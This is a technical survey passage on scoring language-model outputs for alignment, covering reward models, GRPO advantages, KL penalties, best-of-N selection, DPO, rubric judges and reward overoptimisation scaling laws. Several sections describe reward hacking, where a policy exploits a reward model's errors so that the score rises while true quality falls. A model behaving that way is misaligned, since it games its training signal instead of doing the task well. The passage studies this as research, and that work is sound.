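# Reward models, utility functions and consensus scoring in reference-free alignment of language models

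## How a language model is aligned by scoring its own outputs

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and running the model draws one output from that distribution. Training on large collections of text makes the outputs fluent, but it does not make them accurate or useful. Alignment then shifts the distribution toward outputs that people want. Much of the vocabulary of alignment comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards rather than from examples to copy. The model being adjusted is called the policy, and the model before adjustment is called the base policy.

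Most alignment methods draw outputs from the policy, score them, and favour the ones that score well. The score is only a proxy for quality, and it limits how good the policy can become, so its source matters a great deal. It usually comes from human judgements, either directly or through a second model that predicts them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to do without both by scoring the policy's outputs on how much they agree with one another.

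*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translates the English line "3 minutes to go..." into Japanese. The prompt is that line with an instruction to translate it. A human translator had written あと3分, roughly "three more minutes", and a trusted answer like this is called a gold reference. The model's translation meant roughly "it finishes in three minutes", which confuses the time remaining with the time something takes. If someone compares the two translations and marks the human one as better, that judgment is a preference label. A reward model is a separate model trained on many such labels to score a single translation. A utility function scores one translation against another, usually by measuring how close they are in meaning.

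### Sample, score, then select or update

The system generates several outputs for a prompt and scores each one. It can then return the highest-scoring output and discard the rest, as best-of-N does with a reward model's scores. This leaves the model unchanged, so the system must repeat the whole procedure for each new prompt. Alternatively, the system can adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This requires a training run, but afterwards the model needs to generate only one output per prompt.

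Zhihong Shao and colleagues wrote out the training version in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. Take a batch of prompts and freeze a copy of the current policy.
2. Draw a group of G outputs for each prompt from the frozen copy.
3. Run the reward model on every output.
4. Convert the rewards into advantages, which state how far each output stands above or below the rest of its group.
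5. Change the policy's weights so that outputs with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so, then go back to the first step.

The training used about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 outputs per question and one update after each round of sampling. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. The questions came from data already used for supervised training, so the scoring was the new element.

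The reward model in step 3 needs training of its own. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, describe the usual recipe. People see two outputs for a prompt x and choose one, and training adjusts the reward model r to lower

loss = −log [ exp r(x, y⁺) / ( exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where y⁺ is the output they chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. With equal scores it is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69; a lead of 2 points for the chosen output raises it to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. The labels therefore fix only differences between outputs for the same prompt, never an absolute level of quality.

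### The price of leaving the base policy

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training a policy only to maximise a learned reward may lead it to exploit the reward model's errors. Ji and colleagues give two causes of such errors: good preference data is scarce, and training moves the policy toward outputs unlike those of the initial policy, from which the reward model learned.

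The common remedy goes back at least to Ziegler and colleagues, who fitted a reward model to people's choices in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and then charged the policy for drifting. Their objective, still the standard one, is expected reward minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the base policy. The first term is the average reward of outputs drawn from π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. This divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π puts weight on outputs that were improbable under π₀.

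The coefficient β scales the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose training raises the probability of one translation from 1% to 20%. The log ratio is log 20, about 3.0, so with β = 0.1 the objective deducts 0.3 from that translation's reward. Korbak and colleagues, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), describe β as setting how much reward is needed to justify a departure of a given size.

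The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy is the base policy reweighted toward high-reward outputs. Suppose a base policy produces only two translations, a wrong one 80% of the time (reward 0) and a right one 20% of the time (reward 1). With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the right translation 40% of the time. This rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. An output with probability zero under the base policy stays at zero whatever its reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states explicitly. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but an output that is never sampled is never scored, which has much the same effect.

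Some training runs now drop the penalty, as Ichihara and colleagues did by setting β to 0. The evidence on the drawbacks comes from rather specific set-ups. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which deals with turning questions into database queries, compares two runs on a small model. The run that started with β = 0.005 and lowered it to zero by step 80 ended about 2% more accurate than the run with β = 0 throughout. Its outputs also stayed more varied, with entropy, a measure of that variety, falling from 0.40 to 0.20 rather than to 0.10. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without the KL term. But that term measured distance from the policy that had just generated the samples, and the models were trained from scratch, so the result is better evidence about the stability of updates than about the value of staying near a base policy.

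### Grading each output against its group

Step 4 of the loop turns rewards into advantages. For output i in a group of G, GRPO computes

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Let four translations of "3 minutes to go..." receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (This divides the summed squares by 4. Dividing by 3 would give slightly smaller advantages, and *DeepSeekMath* leaves the choice open.) Every token of the first translation, a token being a word or word fragment, then carries an advantage of +1.34, and the update makes those tokens more probable in that context. A clipping rule limits how much a single batch can gain by moving a token's probability away from its value in the frozen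 copy.

The group mean replaces the second network that PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard algorithm, uses to estimate the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, so it adds substantial computation. Shao and colleagues add that reward models learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question, so comparing scores within a group suits how these models are trained.

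Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the gaps between rewards. If the gaps shrink tenfold, so that the four rewards are 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57, the advantages stay exactly the same. The policy update is therefore as strong when the scorer barely separates the outputs as when it separates them clearly, even if the small gaps are only error.

With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives a lone correct answer among 64 an advantage of 7.9. When half the answers are correct, each correct answer gets 1.0. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this favors questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. According to Lambert, this puts less weight on hard questions with a few correct answers,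 which may be among the more valuable ones to learn from.

### A reward scores one output, a utility compares two

So far the score has been a reward R(q, y), a function of a prompt q and a single output y. A utility u(y, y′) scores the output against a second text y′. Ichihara and colleagues use BLEURT as the utility, a learned metric that rates how similar two sentences are. When y′ is the gold reference y*, u(y, y*) works as an ordinary reward, and they trained one version of their model with it for comparison. Without a gold reference, y can be scored against each of the policy's other samples, and the average of these utilities is its consensus score.

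BLEURT is not given the English source line, so its score can reflect the source only through the second text it receives. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) objects to this arrangement even when the second text is a human translation, because the score measures agreement between two texts in the target language, not faithfulness to the source.

Adding the source as a further input helps less than one might hope, because the score from a metric like COMET, which takes source, output and reference together, still depends largely on the text given as the reference. In one experiment, good translations were scored with COMET, then scored again with either the source or the reference replaced by one from an unrelated example. On German-to-English, the mean score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference.

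Gold references can also contain errors. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the annual WMT translation campaigns, in which annotators mark errors in the human reference as well as in the machine outputs. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of its segments contained at least one marked error. For the best systems of 2024, moving closer to the reference was no longer clearly an improvement.

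### What "reference-free" means

"Reference-free" has several meanings because researchers use "reference" for different things. The term is used here as Ichihara and colleagues define it in a footnote: training requires neither gold references nor explicit preference labels, only a utility function for the task and samples from the current policy. Nobody has to write answers or label outputs for the new task, but the utility function may still depend on human judgement. BLEURT's developers, for example, trained it partly on people's ratings of translations.

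In preference training, the "reference model" is usually the base policy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, scores an output by β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π₀ is the reference model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) replaces this with (β/|y|) log π(y|x), the output's average log-probability per token under the current policy, scaled by β. Meng and colleagues call the method reference-free because its loss does not contain π₀, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) uses the term the same way. SimPO also has no KL penalty, though Meng and colleagues found that a small learning rate and varied data, among other things, kept the policy close to where it started. SimPO still needs preference pairs, so it is not reference-free by the definition in the footnote. In one set-up, they drew five responses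 per prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and labelled the best one as chosen and the worst as rejected.

In evaluation, a reference-free metric takes only the source and the output. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) survey such metrics in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* and explain that they are useful because references are expensive and, for tasks like dialogue, hard to define. Translation researchers call this quality estimation, and *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) writes it as f(x, ŷ), where x is the source sentence and ŷ is the candidate translation. This function is a reward because it scores one output alone. BLEURT compares the output with a second text, and it counts as a reference-based metric even when that text is another sample. A training method can therefore be reference-free and still use a reference-based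 metric.

A quality-estimation metric needs no gold reference once it exists. But Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that using such a metric is equivalent to evaluating one generation model with another. The metric is biased towards systems that resemble it and can give lower scores to better outputs, including human-written ones. A system can also search for the outputs that maximise its score. They recommend using such metrics for diagnosis, not to measure progress. These problems are harder to avoid in training, because training on a score is a search for outputs that maximise it.

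For many tasks, nobody has written trusted answers, and any scorer borrowed from elsewhere may have errors that optimisation will exploit. The developer still has the prompts, can sample as many outputs as compute allows, and may also have a function that compares two texts. Where can the score come from without a gold answer or a reliable reward model?

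## What each alignment method asks of its reward

An error in the reward that ruins one alignment method may not affect another. Suppose a reward model adds five points to the score of every output for one prompt. Best-of-N returns the same output as before, because it only compares outputs for a single prompt. But a developer who pools outputs from many prompts and keeps the highest scorers will keep far too many from that one. Or suppose a reward model ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly equal scores. Best-of-N still picks the best of the N outputs, but training on those scores may barely change the policy.

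Fidelity means how closely a score follows real quality on the outputs that optimisation will reach. Different methods depend on different parts of it:

| Method | How it uses the score | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Returns the highest scorer of N outputs | Correct ranking at the very top, within one prompt |
| PPO and GRPO | Raise the probability of outputs that score above average | Correct ranking of likely outputs, with enough spread to give a gradient |
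| Verifiable rewards | Same training, but a rule decides pass or fail | No passes for wrong answers, and both passes and fails among the samples |
| DPO | Trains on labelled pairs, with no separate reward model | Correct labels on outputs like the policy's own |
| Self-rewarding | The policy scores its own outputs and trains on the result | Better judgement than generation |
| Fine-tuning on selected outputs | Trains the policy to copy the winners | Correct ranking at the top, and scores comparable across prompts if all outputs compete in one pool |

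### What preference pairs teach a reward model

The usual loss for reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing p as exp(r) gives the fraction inside that loss, which has a shorter form:

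P( y⁺ preferred to y⁻ ) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The magnitude of the loss's slope is 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. It is 0.12 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by 2 points, 0.5 for a tied pair, and 0.88 for a pair ranked backwards by 2 points. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly on pairs that it ranks against their labels, including pairs that annotators mislabelled.

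The size of a gap reflects how often people would agree. If three people in four choose y⁺, the best-fitting gap is log 3, about 1.1. A large gap means nearly everyone would make the same choice, which can happen even when one output is only slightly better.

Two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt fit the preference labels equally well, but *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that PPO can still produce different policies from them. PPO's value network also has to learn this arbitrary constant for each prompt, while GRPO cancels it by subtracting the mean reward of the responses sampled for the same prompt.

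### Best-of-N depends on the top of the ranking

Best-of-N samples N outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with training under a KL penalty, where the size of the scores also matters. The earlier base policy gave the right translation 20% of the time. At β = 1, doubling that translation's reward raises its probability under the optimal policy for KL-penalized training from 40% to 65%, but it doesn't change which output best-of-N returns.

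*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the distribution of best-of-N outputs. If an output scores higher than a fraction Q of the base policy's outputs, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N·Qᴺ⁻¹. With N = 16, an output at the median keeps only 0.05% of its original probability, while one at the 99th percentile becomes almost 14 times as probable. About 81% of the returned outputs come from the top tenth. The result therefore depends mainly on how accurately the reward ranks the top few percent of outputs, and mistakes in ranking the poor ones hardly matter.

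Gui and colleagues also show that a best-of-N output has a higher reward than a fresh output from the base policy with probability N/(N+1), at a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 16, the probability is 94% and the divergence is 1.84. For any N, the best policy with the same divergence improves on this probability by less than one percentage point, and the gap is largest at N = 2. The result applies to people's preferences only if the reward ranks outputs as people would. If the top of the ranking is wrong, raising N can eventually lower quality.

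### Policy-gradient training also needs spread

PPO and GRPO repeatedly sample outputs and update the model, a loop called policy-gradient training. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that when every output gets the same reward, the gradient carries no information about which output to prefer.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to rewards that are nearly equal. It measures spread by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs sampled from the policy. The paper proves that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), even if the reward model ranks all outputs correctly. If the gaps between rewards shrink tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold and this lower bound rises 4.6 times. GRPO divides by the group's standard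 deviation, which widens the gaps again but also magnifies errors in the rewards.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own outputs from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. This sixth model had perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models.

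After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in quality, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures rest on a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship between accuracy and improvement depends on which models are included. High variance was not enough without accuracy. Among four public reward models, the one with the largest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in quality. The best reward model also differed between policies.

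### A rule can replace the reward model

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. Someone must still supply the answers or the tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks are proxies too, because a parser can misread a correct answer, mathematics checks usually ignore the intermediate steps, and unit tests never cover every case.

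When the reward can take only two values, its spread within a group depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only 47% of groups of 64 outputs contain a correct answer. In the remaining groups, every advantage is zero.

Partial credit restores some spread in the rewards, but it can draw the policy towards mediocre outputs. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with one prompt and unrelated outputs. The push on each output is π(y)·(r(y) − V), where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The push on the mediocre output is then about 90 times as strong as on the best one. The policy can concentrate on the mediocre output and stall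 there, and they prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Giving the mediocre output too low a reward would speed up training.

In tests, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO on prompts that each had two constraints. When the policy started out much better at one constraint than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. The reverse also happened in some cases, so a low starting probability is not enough to predict which scheme will work.

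### DPO and self-rewarding move the score elsewhere

DPO starts from the optimal policy under the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one reward from another. DPO can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

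Each β log ratio is an implicit reward. If training doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the gap in implicit reward is 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss depends only on this gap, so it also falls when both outputs become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

DPO does not need calibration across prompts, but its labels must be correct and must cover the kinds of output the policy will later produce. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never scores new outputs, so if the policy drifts toward a kind of output that no pair covers, nothing in the data corrects the drift.

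In self-rewarding training, the policy generates several outputs for a prompt and scores them itself, following an instruction that describes a good answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring outputs can form a pair for DPO, and the updated policy then repeats the process. This can help only if the policy recognises good outputs more reliably than it produces them. A model that misreads "3 minutes to go..." when translating it may well misread it the same way when judging the translation.

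### Copying the winners of an expensive search

A developer can also run best-of-N or another compute-intensive decoder once over a set of prompts, then train the policy to reproduce the selected outputs, which avoids drawing N outputs for every later prompt. Plain supervised training on the selected outputs gave Gui and colleagues only marginal improvements, and Amini and colleagues found that it gave a poor tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. Both groups had more success with methods that use more of the ranking. Gui and colleagues contrast the best output with the worst, while Amini and colleagues reward an output according to the share of base-policy outputs that it outscores.

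The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for each prompt, which matters when outputs for different prompts compete for places in the training set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained matched reward models with and without a term that fitted each prompt's average score to its average rating, then used each model to select the top 30% of a pool of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

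They also took six existing reward models and subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated on separate responses. This did not change the ranking of responses within any prompt, but it lowered the rating of the selected set by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Selection with the original scores had beaten random selection by only 0.37 to 0.50 points. Reward models evidently learn something useful about the level of each prompt, even though pairwise labels do not require it.

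### Why accuracy on held-out pairs predicts so little about training

The usual test of a reward model counts how often it scores the preferred output higher in pairs it has not seen. *RewardBench* (2024) did this for chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model.

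*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The models that led the original benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on this one.

Benchmark scores predicted task performance better in best-of-16 selection than in PPO training. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and average task performance in best-of-16 selection was 0.87. The PPO tests used 17 reward models and a policy that began with an average task score of 54.1. A DPO model trained on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought PPO to about the DPO level, as long as they matched the policy's lineage and training prompts. Without that match,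 even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. For instance, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for a Tulu 3 policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model.

In two 2026 papers, too, reward-model accuracy only weakly predicted downstream performance. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried ignoring ranking errors in which every wrongly favoured output still scored below the policy's average, since training pushes such outputs down anyway. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted improvement better, but still not well. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, and calls its benchmark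 a faithful predictor. The benchmark predicted better than two earlier ones, but with only six reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps and counts harmless and harmful errors equally. The test pairs also usually come from models other than the policy being trained. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on none of the policy's outputs ranked 76% of pairs correctly on the existing dataset but only 59% on the policy's outputs. The one trained entirely on the policy's outputs scored 63% on the existing dataset and 66% on the policy's outputs. A benchmark made from the existing dataset would have ranked the first model higher, yet reward models of that kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while quality falls.

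### What fidelity costs

Labeling is the most obvious burden. To build and check a test set of 2,830 pairs in three topic areas, Ma and colleagues used five annotators and a final human checker, who rated 5,660 responses on four criteria and sent some back for rewriting twice. Training sets are often far larger, so researchers, including Razin and colleagues, often use an existing reward model instead of people to label them.

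Preference labels for one domain may do little for another. Malik and colleagues found that one preference dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, while another was better for factual accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average. In mathematics, the underlying language model mattered more than the labels. The model with the best overall score on their benchmark scored 98% on staying on topic but 66% on following precise instructions.

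Labels are also needed after training starts. As the policy drifts, developers have to label fresh outputs and retrain the reward model to keep it accurate. A new policy may need a new reward model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of the finished model.

### Do DPO and rubric judges remove the need?

A capable language model might remove the need to train a reward model by grading outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. DPO also avoids training one because it learns directly from pairs, and Malik and colleagues' best PPO run only slightly outperformed it. But a person or a model still has to label the pairs. In the SimPO set-up described earlier, a ranking model supplied the labels, so a learned scorer still determined which outputs the policy was trained to prefer.

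Rubrics make judging easier. Given each user's criteria, the judge that Ma and colleagues used agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of pairs, while no reward model without the criteria exceeded 76% in any topic area. However, the judge's task was easy because they had built each pair so that one response followed the criteria and the other avoided them. Human raters scored the two kinds of response about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for following the criteria. The criteria had also needed human validation.

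Without such criteria, a stronger judge is not clearly better. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose sets with average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, no better than the 3.20 to 3.33 of reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A judge can also pick the right output for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found that judges' accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the policies trained on their verdicts. A measure that also checked their reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on one benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classified the errors of rubric-guided judges and included a category for errors that did not come from the rubric.

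Rubrics can also become outdated as the policy changes. Once most outputs satisfy every item on a checklist, their scores stop differing and the gradient disappears. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* describes DR Tulu, a system that revises its rubrics throughout training so they still separate the policy's outputs. The developer then has to keep the rubric up to date instead of retraining a reward model.

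## What selection does to the errors of a reward model

Suppose four translations of "3 minutes to go..." all deserve a score of 0.5, but a reward model scores them 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Best-of-N returns the last one, which the reward model overrates most. When quality varies too, the winner usually wins partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the reward model's errors average zero over all outputs. Scoring the winner again doesn't help, because a reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time.

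An inflated score is harmless if the selected response is still better than the alternatives. Overoptimisation is worse because stronger selection lowers the actual quality of the response. Which of the two happens depends largely on the size of the rarest errors.

### The winner's error at N = 4 and N = 64

Let each output's score be its true quality plus an independent error, and let both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality at a given score, which here reduces to

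E[ quality | score ] = score · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

The fraction is 1/2, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The highest of 4 scores averages 1.46 and the highest of 64 averages 3.31, so the winner's expected quality is 0.73 at N = 4 and 1.66 at N = 64.

Normal errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. Scaled so that half of its errors are smaller than 0.67 in size, as with the normal errors above, it still produces an error larger than 10 about 4% of the time. Numerical integration then gives the last row of this table:

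| Error in the score | Winner's quality, N = 4 | Winner's quality, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 2.34 |
| Normal (light-tailed) | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| Cauchy (heavy-tailed) | 0.53 | 0.15 |

With Cauchy errors and 64 outputs, the highest score is typically around 20. Almost all of that score is error, and the output that receives it is barely better than a random one.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general result for quality that has a maximum and errors that are independent of quality. As N grows, the winner's quality approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off somewhere above the average if they are Laplace, with tails that fall exponentially, and eventually returns to the average if the tails are heavier. If the errors are instead largest on the worst outputs, even normal errors can make the winner worse than a random choice.

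Something similar happens when answers are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

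N* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) ]

If the means are one point apart and σ_c = 1, N* is about 7 when σ_w = 1.5 and about 3,000 when σ_w = 1.25. A modest change in the spread of wrong answers can determine whether the decline appears in practice. The formula gives the scale of the crossover, not the exact best N.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the base policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula given earlier, log N − (N−1)/N, is an upper bound on this divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, the base policy has two equally probable outputs, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-N can at most return the better output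 every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at N = 64.

The formula is close to exact when the N samples rarely contain repeats. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2N(N−1)δ. For N = 64 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is less than 0.01. Long answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers and short translations often do not.

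As noted earlier, best-of-N's chance of beating a base-policy output is close to the best possible at a given divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for average reward when outputs are long. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. The result applies only to the reward being maximised, so it doesn't guarantee good outputs if that reward is wrong.

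### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation without paying people to judge every output. They replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

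Two simple curves fitted the gold scores. With d = √KL and the base policy's average set to zero, they are

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 and successfully tested it at N up to 60,000.

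The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so equal divergence doesn't indicate equal optimisation across the two methods.

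The decline also rules out the simplest account of reward-model error, in which quality is normally distributed and the error is normal and independent of quality. Under that account, a higher score always means higher expected quality, as in the worked example. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have some other distribution or that something besides independent noise was involved.

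### What later work changed

Overoptimisation can occur without a trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, measured by GPT-4-judged win rates, in DPO and related methods. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data do not single out the formula as the correct one.

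Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain over the base policy ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m). Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to use.

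To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M fitted the peak gold reward with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. Log M fitted almost as well for that proxy, at 0.990, but √log M did significantly better for the larger ones. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. The 500-fold increase in comparisons across the tested range raises √log M by only 40%. Each peak is at the N that gave the highest gold reward, and a developer would not have the gold model to find it.

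The decline may also be less common than the 2022 curves suggest. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 stored responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as N exceeded 1, and Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B lost about 17 points each. The other combinations are known to be safe only up to N = 32, because a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores would rarely show up in a sample that small.

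A reward model that works in one format can also fail in another. When the Tulu-3 reward model received both question and answer on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 64. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and dropped by 6 points by N = 256. Masking the question but keeping the chat format produced no clear decline, so the change of format may have caused the failure.

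### What coverage and average error allow

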